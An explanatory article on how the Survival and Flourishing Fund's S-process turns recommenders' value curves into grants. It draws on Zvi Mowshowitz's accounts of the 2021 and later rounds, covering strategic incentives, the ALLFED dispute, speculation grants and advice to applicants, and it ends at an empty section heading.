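# Zvi Mowshowitz on recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund

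## The fund and how its process allocates money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant recommendations for a few wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its goal is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and much of the money goes to groups that work on the dangers of advanced AI. According to the copy of SFF's homepage on Longterm Wiki, SFF organized about $152 million in gifts and grants between 2019 and 2025. For each round, it assembles a panel of recommenders, who read the applications and estimate how valuable funding would be to each applicant. The S-process, short for "Simulation Process", then turns their separate estimates into grant amounts.

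Zvi Mowshowitz, then known for long posts about Covid-19, was one of six recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in the second half of 2021, and he published an account of it that December. Beth Barnes and Oliver Habryka also made their names public, while the other three stayed anonymous. In a podcast with Austin Chen, *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka said that he had built the S-process in collaboration with SFF. The fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) and *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) also list him as a recommender in earlier rounds.

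The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) estimated in its *SFF-2021-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021) that it would distribute between $8 million and $12 million. The grants in its *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) total $9.6 million for 17 organizations. Tallinn gave $8.86 million, the Casey and Family Foundation $500,000, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb $250,000.

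Mowshowitz stated that he is not an effective altruist and has deep disagreements with effective altruism (EA), a movement with its own funders and organizations that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. SFF has no formal tie to EA, and Mowshowitz said the person who runs it does not consider himself part of the movement. Mowshowitz still judged that the EA world had largely captured this round, because most of the money went to applicants with EA branding in their titles.

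Mowshowitz's arithmetic is correct. Grants that went through the Centre for Effective Altruism or the Effective Altruism Foundation, plus those to Lightcone Infrastructure, which he included, total $5.69 million, or 59 percent. But the "EA-branded" label is loose, because small projects often have an established charity receive money on their behalf, and applications carried both names. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, would count as EA-branded because of its host. The two EA grantmaking funds on the list, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, received $2.1 million between them. His wider claim, that EA reputations and relationships influenced decisions, is based on what he saw in the meetings.

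### From application to grant

Tallinn picked the panel, with some input from the other funders. He asked people he thought would do the job well, then chose among those who were willing, using a few rules of thumb and some randomness. He wanted a variety of perspectives and a mix of newcomers and repeat participants.

The recommenders looked through the applications, declared their conflicts of interest, and voted on each conflict at the first meeting. Someone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not join the discussion or fund it. This hurts an applicant less than it would on an ordinary committee, because any other recommender can still fund it. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from Lightcone because he often writes on LessWrong, the forum it runs, and a close friend of his works there. He believes this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money, though it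 still received $880,000. The same rule would have barred Habryka, who heads Lightcone, from funding it.

After a first pass through the applications, each recommender entered numbers for how much different amounts of money to each applicant would contribute to long-term survival and flourishing, as the funders would understand it. Tallinn was available for questions, but recommenders still had to decide how far to follow their own values and how far to guess at his. They revised their numbers over three further meetings, one of them optional, each lasting hours. The software identified their largest disagreements, and they voted on which to discuss. They could not change their numbers after the last meeting.

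The list of applicants included a fictitious one named "hold". Money that a recommender allocated to it went back to the funders for later rounds, so a grant to a real charity had to be worth more than saving the money. The value of saving was hard to estimate because someone else would spend the money later.

The funders decided how much money each recommender would direct. They entered what the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes as value functions for deferring to each recommender, just as the recommenders entered value functions for charities. In 2021 the recommender who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least, or about three times as much counting money returned to "hold". Funders could also adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process had not endorsed.

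That freedom makes grants harder to predict. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a recommender from the 2026 round complained that budgets settle only at the very end, so even recommenders have little idea what each applicant will receive. The recommender conceded that the arrangement does keep large-scale power with the funder, and liked the basic idea of having several people with different outlooks each direct money to what they judge best.

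### Value curves and turns of $1,000

A recommender's numbers for one applicant form a value curve, which states how much each further dollar is worth. In 2021 three settings fixed it. The first-dollar value set the starting height, the last useful dollar set the amount at which the curve reaches zero, and the concavity set its bend. Without any bend the curve is a straight line:

v(x) = v₀(1 − x/L)

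Here v₀ is the value of the first dollar, L is the last useful dollar, x is the money the applicant has received so far in the simulation, and v(x) is the value of the next dollar. If v₀ is 10 and L is $200,000, the next dollar is worth 5 once the applicant has received $100,000.

The software then allocates the money in turns. On each turn, it acts for one recommender and gives $1,000 to the applicant with the highest remaining value on that recommender's curves, after accounting for what everyone has given so far. This continues until the budgets run out.

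In an invented example, recommenders A and B direct $100,000 each. A values the first dollar to charity X at 10 and the first dollar to charity Y at 5, while B values them at 0 and 8. Every curve is straight, with L at $200,000. Every $1,000 A allocates goes to X, because even when X has $99,000, A values the next dollar there at just over 5, compared with about 2.5 for Y, which B has been funding. B puts everything into Y, so X and Y end with $100,000 each. The result would be the same if B thought X was actively harmful rather than merely useless.

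To be funded, an applicant needed one champion, a recommender who valued it highly enough to fund it whatever the others thought. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intends this, and notes that its system favors things that at least one recommender is excited to fund over things that all of them are excited to fund. Mowshowitz served again three years later and again concluded, in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024), that applicants mostly need to find a champion.

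The formula also cannot compare recommender A's enthusiasm with B's. If A multiplied every value by a thousand, A's $100,000 would still go to the same places, because only A's values determine how it is allocated. One recommender has more influence than another only when the funders assign them a larger budget.

### What a recommender could gain by shading the numbers

Suppose, in the same invented example, that A now values Y at 8, as B does, and that B has another favorite, Z, with a first-dollar value of 6, which A does not care about. If both enter honest numbers, X gets about $98,000, Y about $72,000 (nearly all from B) and Z about $30,000. If B pretends to have no interest in Y, A funds it instead, and Y gets $33,000, Z $100,000 and X $67,000. This outcome is worth about 9 percent more than the honest one by B's true curves. If B thinks X is harmful, B also benefits from the cut of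 almost a third in X's grant.

Mowshowitz described the central dynamic of the late stages as one in which several recommenders agreed that a charity deserved money, but whoever paid for it had less left for other priorities. By then everyone could see a likely version of the final allocation and how much money changing a setting would move. He found strategic moves especially tempting when someone else was thinking of funding a group that he considered harmful.

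Mowshowitz thinks that honest estimates of how much good different charities do should differ by factors of ten or more. Nobody entered such numbers. The recommenders in effect ranked the applicants and spaced them out, which changes where the money goes. With straight curves, equal L and first-dollar values of 10 and 5, a recommender acting alone starts funding the lower-valued charity once the other has half of all the money it can use. With values of 1,000 and 5, this happens only once the other has 99.5 percent. If Mowshowitz is right about the real differences, honest estimates would have concentrated the grants far more.

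A recommender who wanted to give an exact sum could also choose an extreme bend, so that the curve stayed high up to that sum and then fell sharply. Mowshowitz called this "a hack and rather dishonest" for anyone who took the inputs seriously. By 2024 recommenders were building their curves from straight segments, which let them express that preference openly.

Mowshowitz reports that he resolved to "trust the process" and that the other recommenders did the same. He is only one participant, and he could hardly have detected a carefully distorted curve. His account is still believable, because the recommenders had to explain their views to one another for hours, and anyone who distorted their curve too much risked a smaller budget and not being invited back.

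Confusion may be the more common problem. The 2026 critique describes an experienced recommender whose curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The recommender changed some of the curves after the critic objected. A recommender from the round who suspected the example was about their own curves replied that the figures made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the critique.

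### Grants that other recommenders think harmful

When several people can each act alone, one overly optimistic person is enough for an act to go ahead, however cautious the others are. This is called the unilateralist's curse. If, hypothetically, each of six recommenders had an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them would fund it is 47 percent.

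Mowshowitz thinks society prohibits and centrally plans far too much, and he would generally rather let people do things. But he thought the S-process was permissive to an extreme, since a project that most of the panel considered very harmful could easily get money.

Recommenders restrained one another mainly through persuasion. Several organizations that some recommenders at first meant to fund received nothing after others argued that the organizations would do harm. Mowshowitz also mentions an "ultimatum" for extreme cases. He believes someone would have used it if one particular organization had been about to receive money, and wonders whether it would have worked.

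The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) explains that, under the earlier rules, any recommender could veto an organization's appearance on the public list of endorsed grants, though the funder could still pay the grant. In 2021 Mowshowitz would have felt obliged to use the veto on one grant, and on two more that nearly went through, because leaving it unused would have looked like approval. Others saw the same problem, and the six panel members also voted unanimously to abolish the veto, so that the list could be complete and nobody's silence would count as an endorsement.

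Mowshowitz would have vetoed one grant, $485,000 to the AI Objectives Institute, which applied through the Foresight Institute. He called it the only funded organization he viewed as an active negative. He acknowledged that it did some worthwhile research on getting AI systems to do what people actually want, but he objected to the rest of its agenda. He placed it among groups whose main worry about AI is that it will be too capitalist, biased or undemocratic, and he feared giving influence to people he considered badly wrong about important things. Some of the other recommenders had a milder worry, that such politics would give AI safety a bad name. His argument depends on a judgment about the institute's aims that he did not explain in detail, and at least one recommender who had the same application valued it enough to fund it.

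He proposed letting recommenders enter negative values to represent harm, visible to the others. Each of the others would then decide how to respond, distinguishing between changing a number because they were persuaded and changing it to defer to a colleague while still disagreeing. He also proposed that, before the individual turns began, the system fund the organizations that most recommenders would have funded if each had controlled all the money. Recommenders would then not have to contest who pays for a shared favorite.

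The negative values in this plan would be for information only. If one recommender's negative value could cancel another's positive one, their scales would have to be comparable, and anyone could block a grant by entering a large enough negative number. Mowshowitz had tried to devise mathematical solutions and found that all of them created horrible strategic incentives.

### How the rules changed

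SFF lets recommenders publicly disendorse grants. *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* (2022) included controversial grants that some recommenders wished to disendorse. Later lists mark such grants with an asterisk, and the applicants keep the money. In 2025, SFF recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, a grant that received at least two disendorsements.

By 2024 SFF was also using a synthetic mean recommender, a simulated panel member with its own budget, whose curves are the average of everyone else's. In the original example with A and B, its first-dollar values would be 5 for X and 6.5 for Y, so it would start with Y, the charity that both of them like. Figures in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) show that the synthetic recommender directed $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended. The Future Society,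 Pour Demain and History Lab were recommended money only through it, because no individual's budget had reached them but enough of the panel thought reasonably well of them. This comes close to Mowshowitz's idea of funding shared favorites first, but the synthetic recommender allocates its money in turn with the others and controls only about a tenth of the total, so the contest over who pays for shared favorites remains.

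A larger change was the division of recommenders into tracks with different emphases. SFF created the Freedom and Fairness tracks in 2024, according to its *S-Process Tracks* (2026). The Freedom Track looks for work against concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track looks for uses of AI that empower the disempowered. Each has three recommenders, compared with six on the Main Track, and all three tracks may fund any eligible application. Mowshowitz joined the Freedom Track and found it isolating because he could compare notes with only two other people. Discussion had been the main restraint on harmful grants in 2021, so separating the recommenders probably weakened that restraint.

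The AI Objectives Institute applied again that year and received $538,000. Of this, $419,000 came from Fairness Track recommenders and $119,000 from the synthetic mean recommender. The Main and Freedom tracks contributed nothing. Mowshowitz was a recommender in the round, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list shows no disendorsement beside the grant. He may have changed his mind, or he may have chosen not to object formally.

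Funder weighting now matters more than the twofold spread of 2021 suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that Freedom Track recommenders directed $13.99 million, compared with an advance estimate of $2 million to $4 million.

| 2025 recommenders | Number | Advance estimate | Directed | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
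| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |

The averages imply that the recommender with the largest total directed at least seven times as much as the one with the smallest. The Freedom total combines the recommendations of Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and a third person who stayed anonymous, and SFF gave no individual figures. Tallinn, the only funder that year, set the weights, so the three could not have awarded themselves the extra money. Most of it went to projects that weren't solely about freedom, since applications that targeted freedom alone received $1.11 million from all recommenders combined. SFF acknowledged that recommenders had crossed track boundaries so often that the distinctions meant less. For 2026, SFF again budgeted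 $2 million to $4 million for the Freedom Track.

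## How recommenders judge applications with little time

Mowshowitz spent many hours on the work in 2021, but he thought this was far less time than $9.6 million warranted. Besides attending the meetings, he read applications, did research, talked to other recommenders individually and met some applicants. At the first meeting, the recommenders said which organizations they wanted to investigate. They could ignore late applications.

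After the first round of values, the recommenders focused on those where a change might affect how the money was allocated. Mowshowitz thinks they all fixed clear mistakes in their other values, but did not think carefully about the ones unlikely to matter. An applicant whom everyone had placed well below the funding threshold on a first reading was therefore unlikely to be reconsidered.

### The screening questions

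Mowshowitz says recommenders usually judge an application by working through a series of questions. They first ask what cause the project serves and whether that cause matters, then what the applicants plan to do and whether the plan would achieve anything. Next they ask whether the applicants will really attempt what they describe and can carry it out. If the answers are good enough, recommenders consider whether the project could backfire and whether anything about it makes people uncomfortable funding it or being associated with it. Finally, they consider how much money the applicants requested, how much they could use, and whether other funders should pay instead.

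A recommender can answer the questions about cause and plan from the application. Trust and competence are harder to judge this way, and Mowshowitz's question about competence includes "Do we know you?"

Two fundraising projects got as far as the later questions. One sought pledges of future donations from company founders, and the other sought to win over heirs to fortunes. Mowshowitz found both deeply wrong because he expected them to attract people who wanted money and power for themselves. Judging by their comments, most of the other recommenders did not share his discomfort. Neither project got money, but he attributed this to a calculation that the return would be poor.

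In 2021 these questions worked as a pass-or-fail test, because the panel had more money than good applicants it knew of. Mowshowitz says an applicant mostly had to convince someone that funding it was better than doing nothing. The straight-line value curve makes the point concrete. A recommender with plenty of money keeps funding an applicant until the next dollar is worth no more than a dollar saved in "hold", so the grant comes to

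G = L(1 − h/v₀)

where h is the value of a saved dollar, and L and v₀ are again the last useful dollar and the first-dollar value. Take h as 1 and L as $200,000. An applicant with a first-dollar value of 2 gets $100,000, and one with a value of 10 gets $180,000. An applicant valued at 0.9 gets nothing. Being five times as good as another acceptable applicant adds 80 percent to the grant, while falling just short of the bar costs all of it. For a recommender with few hours to spare, it made sense to spend them on whether doubtful applicants were good enough, and not on ranking the good ones.

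### Reputation in place of investigation

When the recommenders had no time to check whether an applicant was competent, they went by general impressions. Mowshowitz describes people who largely know one another trying to work out who can carry out their plans, and says one vague sentence of concern could hurt an applicant quite a bit. Checking such a concern may take hours. He thinks this made the panel averse to risk, since an organization with ordinary, concrete successes is easier to vouch for than one attempting something important that will probably fail.

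One recommender's impression can also influence the others. Suppose a recommender mentions a bad meeting with an applicant. Two others, who know nothing about the applicant, lower their values, and a fourth sees three low values and does the same. Four people now seem to agree, but only because of one meeting. Economists call this an information cascade. The S-process offers some protection because a single champion can still fund the applicant, unless the champion has been influenced too.

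A recommender's comments can also lead to grants they disagree with. At one meeting, Mowshowitz asked a question about the EA Infrastructure Fund, and the discussion clarified another recommender's view of it. That recommender then funded it at a level Mowshowitz thought much too high, and it received $699,000. He felt "a little sick" about the result but accepted that the process was supposed to work this way.

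The EA Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund pass money on to smaller projects. Their supporters on the panel argued that such funds use cheaper labor and find projects that SFF's recommenders have no time to evaluate. Mowshowitz granted that this argument had some merit. He considered most of the Long-Term Future Fund's choices reasonable, but worried that the fund might be aiming to "seem reasonable". More than a fifth of the round's money went to the two funds, which would then choose projects to give it to.

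Applicants whom a recommender knows can have an advantage even if the recommender has no wish to favor friends, and the advantage grows as the bar for funding rises. In an invented example, a typical applicant is worth 3, and two unusually good ones are each worth 10. The recommender has worked with the people behind one of them and estimates its value at 9. The other is a stranger with an impressive application. One reading is weak evidence, so a careful recommender moves only halfway from 3 to 10, to an estimate of 6.5. If the bar for funding is 5, both get money. If it is 8, only the acquaintance does, because the recommender, though reasoning correctly, has too little evidence about the stranger.

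### The case of ALLFED

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) works on ways to feed people if a catastrophe such as a nuclear war ruins normal farming. Several doubts about it circulated in the 2021 round. According to Mowshowitz, the substantive complaint was that ALLFED had miscalculated the annual probability of nuclear war by averaging a range of survey estimates and using the average for every future year. ALLFED had also reportedly left the error uncorrected after someone pointed it out. That is more damaging than the miscalculation itself because it bears on whether an organization can be trusted.

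Lukas Finnveden gave a simple example of the statistical point in a comment on Mowshowitz's post. Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war is either 20 percent or 1 percent, with even odds. For the first year the average, 10.5 percent, is correct. Compounding it over ten years gives

1 − 0.895¹⁰ ≈ 67%

But the world has one risk level or the other, so the right method is to work out the ten-year risk for each and then average:

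1 − ½(0.80¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 49%

(Finnveden's comment says 45 percent, an arithmetic slip.) The two answers differ because every peaceful year is evidence that the risk is low. After ten years without a war, the probability that the risk is 20 percent a year has fallen from one half to about one in nine, so the best estimate for the eleventh year is 3 percent rather than the original 10.5 percent.

David Denkenberger, ALLFED's co-founder, replied under Mowshowitz's post that the estimate was sound. He confirmed that someone had suggested an update and said that smart people disagreed about it. The figure ALLFED cited came from a fault tree analysis, which breaks an accidental war into the steps that must all occur and estimates the probability of each. In this one, a false alarm has to pass from a first conference of officials to a more serious one, and leaders then have to decide to launch.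 For a step that had never happened in n opportunities, the analysis started from a uniform prior, which treats every probability as equally likely, and updated it on that record. The resulting average estimate is 1/(n + 2), or about 8 percent for a step that failed to occur on ten occasions. Denkenberger argued that the figure already accounted for the absence of war, so adjusting for it again would count it twice.

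He added that the analysis covered only a war between the United States and Russia that began with a false alarm. Deliberate attacks, accidental detonations and wars involving China would raise the total. He also said that ALLFED's conclusion was robust, because overturning it required setting all of the three to five most important parameters to the pessimistic ends of their ranges.

The double-counting argument is right for the years the study's data covered. It does not address the years since, or a forecast that runs decades ahead, where the estimate should keep falling as long as peace lasts. ALLFED accepted both points in the correction of March 2022. Denkenberger reported that it had updated the fault tree result for the years without war since the data ended, and had lowered the annual probability further for the future. To avoid claiming too much, it added nothing for the other kinds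 of war. In the revised model, work on resilient foods was still highly competitive with work on advanced AI safety. Mowshowitz added a postscript to his section on ALLFED.

The critics had found a real flaw, but it was unfair to say that ALLFED had simply left a known error uncorrected, because ALLFED had a reason that took some reading to assess. The flaw was also too small to settle the matter. In Finnveden's example, the wrong method overstates the ten-year risk by a little over a third, while Mowshowitz sees tenfold differences between charities. Mowshowitz made his own calculation of ALLFED's impact and, according to Denkenberger, recognized that even a much lower probability of war would not change the overall conclusion.

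ALLFED did well despite the doubts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a $979,000 recommendation for it, the third-largest total in the round. An applicant facing the same doubts without a strong supporter would have received nothing, and the explanation would still have come only in a comment after the money had been allocated.

### More applicants and no more time

In 2024, Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications to evaluate, more than twice as many as in 2021, and the same amount of time. Each recommender's decisions directed around $1 million. The three or four meetings lasted three hours each, which left at most about seven minutes to discuss each applicant. He assumes nearly everyone worked substantially longer than they had agreed to. The split into tracks also made it hard to divide the work.

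Mowshowitz read most applications once, opened some of the links and documents, and judged that the applicant had little chance of reaching his bar. He still chose each one's value carefully, because it would count toward the curves of the synthetic mean recommender. For a smaller group, he emailed people who might know more, and for some he arranged a call. Even the applicants he investigated most usually got 30 to 60 minutes on the phone and rarely more than that in other research, not counting the group discussions.

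In 2021 a decent project had to avoid looking bad, but by 2024 good applicants wanted far more money than there was. Mowshowitz knew he could not fund even everything he rated "shut up and take my money". If an application did not quickly give him a reason to rate it that highly, he moved on, even though the project might be excellent.

Mowshowitz was most confident when he had one signal that was very hard to fake, such as a person he trusted who worked on the project or vouched for it, or a major accomplishment or piece of excellent work that he could verify, often personally. An unknown applicant can offer only the second kind of signal. Asked whether this creates a problem of insiders and outsiders, he answers "Oh, hell yes", and says he tried to correct for it but probably not enough. He apologized to applicants whose projects might have won him over with more investigation.

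Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped Mowshowitz "only so much" in 2024. AI has improved greatly since, and SFF uses it more. In the comments on Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), a commenter writing as one of SFF's organizers says the 2026 round used AI in five to ten ways. One was to suggest improvements to recommenders' notes, using a checklist of seven features that made past notes useful. Better tools can read documents that nobody had time to open, and could have traced ALLFED's figure back to the fault tree in minutes. They are less helpful for judging whether a stranger will do what the application promises when the only evidence is what the stranger wrote.

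### Hired help and an earlier filter

In 2021 Mowshowitz proposed hiring people to investigate applicants for the recommenders. This would have taken a small share of the money, since 1 percent of that round was $96,000. An investigator could have asked ALLFED for its side before the final meeting and called the references of applicants nobody on the panel knew. But if all six recommenders read the same memo, they could all adopt its mistakes, which would start a new cascade. Two short reports by different people would be safer than one long one.

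Habryka's new funding platform, Lightcone Commons, has adopted a version of the idea. According to *Lightcone Commons*, a screening team reads each application as it arrives and adds several one-to-five-star ratings, subject tags and a score from Pangram, which detects AI-written text. Evaluators, who do the recommenders' job there, get AI tools and 2 percent of the money they direct. They should expect to work at least 40 to 50 hours at the start, and they may skip applications outside their expertise. One reader asked whether the staff's own criteria would end up steering the money. Evaluators can ignore the stars, but those short of time will be tempted to start with the five-star applications.

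SFF has mainly dealt with recommenders' limited time by reducing the number of applications that reach them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, names this preliminary evaluation as the one change to the core process since 2021. It is done through speculation grants, which go out faster than grants from the main round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025) describes about 40 "speculators", including Mowshowitz, who have roughly $20 million between them and can each approve a grant alone. In 2024 a speculation grant of $10,000 or more put an applicant into the main round. SFF subtracts the speculation grant from whatever the main round recommends, and the applicant keeps the money even if the recommenders would have given less.

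Later recommenders also score the speculators. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's example, Alice has a budget of $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant to an institute. That grant is worth $33,000 of the round's most valuable dollars, according to the next panel's value curves. Tallinn has set aside enough to pay three times the rated value of all such grants, so Alice gets $99,000 back and her budget becomes $249,000. A poor rating would have shrunk her budget. If Alice is also a recommender, the software leaves out her own values when it scores her grant.

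Mowshowitz calls this a strong quality filter and credits it with part of the improvement in 2024. He also sees the applications as a speculator, so he is well placed to compare them before and after the filter. But neither he nor SFF has shown how many good applicants it turns away, and the scoring can't show this because it covers only grants that speculators made.

The filter gives an outsider about 40 chances to find one interested person. But a speculator who wants a larger budget has reason to pick what the next panel will like, so the panel's blind spots can also affect the earlier stage. The two groups also overlap, with five of the nine recommenders the Survival and Flourishing Fund named for 2025 appearing on that year's public list of speculators.

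The Survival and Flourishing Fund states in its 2026 rules that over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Applicants can easily misread this figure as encouragement, but it is a share of the applications that recommenders evaluated, not of everyone who applied. If 400 organizations applied, 100 received speculation grants and recommenders added 4 others, the figure would be 96 percent, although about three-quarters of the applicants were not evaluated.

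A recommender can still rescue an application by "whitelisting" it, which SFF says is rare. Recommenders must skim every application that has a speculation grant, and may ignore the substance of the rest. Applicants who fail at this stage don't learn which question they did badly on, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) gives feedback only to those it recommends for funding. It invites those it rejects to apply again, because each round has new recommenders with different views. Lightcone Commons has dropped the filter, and its evaluators can consider any application on the same terms.

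## What applicants are advised to do, and what happened when they did it

Mowshowitz's 2021 account gives applicants ten recommendations for getting more money, more often, from the S-process as it then worked. He warned that these were not a list of things he would like organizations to do.

| Why it works | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Applying costs little | Apply at all |
| Value curves reward capacity to spend | Ask for a large sum; have a credible case for spending it |
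| Recommenders have little time | Tell a legible story of impact within a known cause; show basic competence; show that you share the cause's goals |
| Recommenders trust people they know | Associate with insiders without creating a clear conflict of interest |
| Recommenders fear harm and embarrassment | Avoid obvious potential harms; avoid associations that make people uncomfortable; don't be caught lying |

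Mowshowitz saw one advantage in secrecy, since applicants who don't know which tactics work will tend to apply more honestly. He published the list anyway because insiders usually know how such a process works, so secrecy favors them over outsiders. Publishing only partly fixed this, because he posted the account on his own blog, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers were already insiders.

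### Why it paid to ask for more

Mowshowitz advised making at least an honest, low-effort application, because recommenders wanted to find things to fund and would overlook minor flaws. The application was short, and the 17 organizations funded in 2021 received an average of $565,000. If applying takes $1,000 of staff time, a 1 percent chance of $100,000 is enough to break even. Mowshowitz knew of a group that applied while almost certain that SFF would reject it. SFF did, and he still thought the attempt was worthwhile.

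Good applicants were scarce enough that Mowshowitz looked for some himself. He brought in Emergent Ventures India, the economist Tyler Cowen's program of grants for promising people, and it received $115,000. He also asked the economist Robin Hanson about projects using prediction markets, but Hanson had nobody to run one.

Asking for a large sum works partly through anchoring, since a recommender who has to name a maximum will start from the applicant's figure. The rest follows from the value curve. On a straight line that falls from v₀ to zero at L, the last useful dollar, the next dollar is worth half as much as the first when

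v₀(1 − x/L) = v₀/2, which gives x = L/2

A recommender who stops there gives $100,000 if L is $200,000, and $200,000 if L is $400,000, even though the project is no better. The applicant has only persuaded the recommender that it could use another $200,000.

Improving the project increases the grant less than raising L does. If a saved dollar is worth 1, doubling the first-dollar value from 2 to 4 raises the grant from half of L to three-quarters of L, a 50 percent increase, while doubling L doubles the grant. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that an applicant's claimed capacity could easily matter far more than anyone's excitement about the applicant.

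The weakest acceptable applicants also had the most reason to exaggerate. For an applicant with a first-dollar value of 10 to receive the full amount it needs, L must be set only 11 percent above that amount. For an applicant with a value of 2, L must be double the amount needed, and for one with a value of 1.25, it must be five times the amount.

Recommenders could bend the curve to stay high for longer, but it still had to reach zero at L. If the curve were v₀(1 − (x/L)⁴), for instance, a recommender who stopped at half the first-dollar value would give 84 percent of L. An organization that needed $200,000 and admitted it had no use for more would get $168,000. A more extreme bend would get closer to the full sum, but Mowshowitz considered this hack rather dishonest. Entering $400,000 as the last useful dollar avoided the shortfall, but would probably give the organization much more than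 it needed. He thought the panel's corrections for all this fell far short of removing the bias.

The applicant still had to give recommenders a plausible reason to enter the larger figure. Even a weak reason could be enough, such as not having to raise money next year. Many organizations have good uses for a first sum and could also spend a second, so the true curve drops sharply between the two. The 2021 settings had no good way to show such a drop. Mowshowitz added that a very sharp drop would also be suspicious, because an organization can't be sure what other funders will pay for.

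His example of an applicant that lost out is the Topos Institute, a group of mathematicians whose work he thought might help with AI safety. He was excited to fund it, although it applied late and didn't share his view of the dangers. He later regretted not giving it more, which he blamed on the default curves and on Topos asking for only a reasonable amount. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $450,000 for Topos, twelfth of the 17 and just below the AI Objectives Institute, the one grantee he considered harmful. The list does not include what applicants requested, so his explanation rests on his memory of setting the curve. Topos received another $220,000 in 2025. According to the fund, $211,000 of this came from the Freedom Track, where Mowshowitz was one of three recommenders.

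### Legible stories

Legibility is how easily an outsider with little time can see what an organization does and why it matters. Mowshowitz's example is a group that writes papers on AI policy. The papers point out that safe AI costs more than unsafe AI and call for regulation. They compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cutting corners but both would be better off if neither did. The panel's reaction to such plans was roughly "that's something that does something, I guess". A recommender can tell within a minute which cause the work serves and what it produces, without thinking through whether the papers will change anything.

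Mowshowitz expected nothing meaningful from most of them. The best defense he could think of was that officials may start to listen only after someone has written the right paper, in the right tone, many times for different audiences.

Applicants could also say that they would gain influence, pass grants on to others or raise more money. Mowshowitz found it odd that the panel accepted influence as a clear result, because influence may not lead to anything. In his view, what EA conventionally counts as impact largely matches whatever increases EA's own power, and he left readers to decide whether this was a coincidence. This may be partly because a group can easily report a meeting with a minister, while many people can claim credit for a change in policy. He thought the strongest case of this kind was Alpenglow, which had shown that it could get useful people heard. It received $885,000,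 though he still thought SFF had paid more than its share.

Several applicants wanted to prevent nuclear war, and one of them proposed a show called "Radioactive Road Tripping". Mowshowitz thought the goal mattered a great deal but could not see how raising awareness would make war less likely. None of these groups received serious consideration.

Ambitious projects have a harder time getting funded because they usually have few results to show. Suppose one group attempts projects that each have a 5 percent chance of success and are worth 100 if they succeed, while another attempts projects that each have a 90 percent chance and are worth 1. On average, the first group's projects are worth more than five times as much. But after three attempts there is an 86 percent chance that the first group has had no successes, while the second has almost certainly had at least one. A recommender who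 asks about track records will conclude that the second group is the competent one. Mowshowitz compares this to academia, where a steady supply of small results brings in more grants. In 2024 he still found it hard to get people to back long shots, such as abstract mathematics that might turn out to matter enormously. Groups that succeed gain little from it, because a group that already has all the money it can use gets no bonus for an outsized result.

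The causes that SFF recognizes have changed somewhat, though AI still dominates. It accounted for about $29 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Mowshowitz wrote in 2021 that he would have set aside any animal welfare charity as irrelevant to the round's purpose. In 2026, SFF opened separate rounds for animal welfare, climate change, and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million for each.

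### Competence, friends and reputation

Three applicants in 2021 wanted to improve how people do science, and Mowshowitz liked all three ideas. New Science convinced him that it could carry out its plan, and it received $500,000. SocialMinds did not convince him and received nothing. PrivateARPA also received nothing, but he is less comfortable about that decision. His notes on it were lost, and he worries that he relied too much on other people's impressions.

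Knowing insiders helped an applicant hear about the fund, learn what it wanted and earn trust. The nonprofit Ought, which was building research tools on GPT-3, an early AI language model, received $542,000. Mowshowitz at first thought Ought would do harm by speeding up routine paper-writing more than original thought. He didn't know the team, and much of the other recommenders' support seemed to come from knowing it. He eventually became mildly positive and stopped objecting, though he remained unsure what Ought was doing. An unknown team with the same confusing application would probably have done worse. Being too close to a recommender could also hurt an applicant, because the conflict rule kept Mowshowitz from funding Lightcone and the Median Foundation, the latter of which received nothing.

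The panel accepted some risk of harm from a project that looked very valuable. It was much more cautious with less impressive projects, and often approved a cheap one that might not do much good if it seemed unlikely to do damage. This favors harmless applicants over those who might achieve more. The recommenders also debated whether scientific progress is itself dangerous because it could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They agreed to treat progress as good but discount it for that worry, and to count anything that particularly sped up AGI as bad.

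Several organizations made recommenders uneasy because of what their people had done or whom they had associated with. Mowshowitz thought a funder needs some filter against bad actors, but said this one "wasn't exactly a robust justice system". In practice, applicants had to make sure nobody complained loudly about them.

The last recommendation concerns getting caught lying, but applicants could also lose money by being honest. ALLFED probably lost some over its disputed estimate of nuclear war, although nobody showed that it had lied. Mowshowitz also had a call with the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with better laws than the countries around them. He hoped such cities would allow things that rich countries forbid, such as challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. By his own account, he did a poor job of hiding which answers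 he wanted. The institute told him that it didn't do that kind of work. He praised its honesty, but it received no grant.

### What applicants did in 2024

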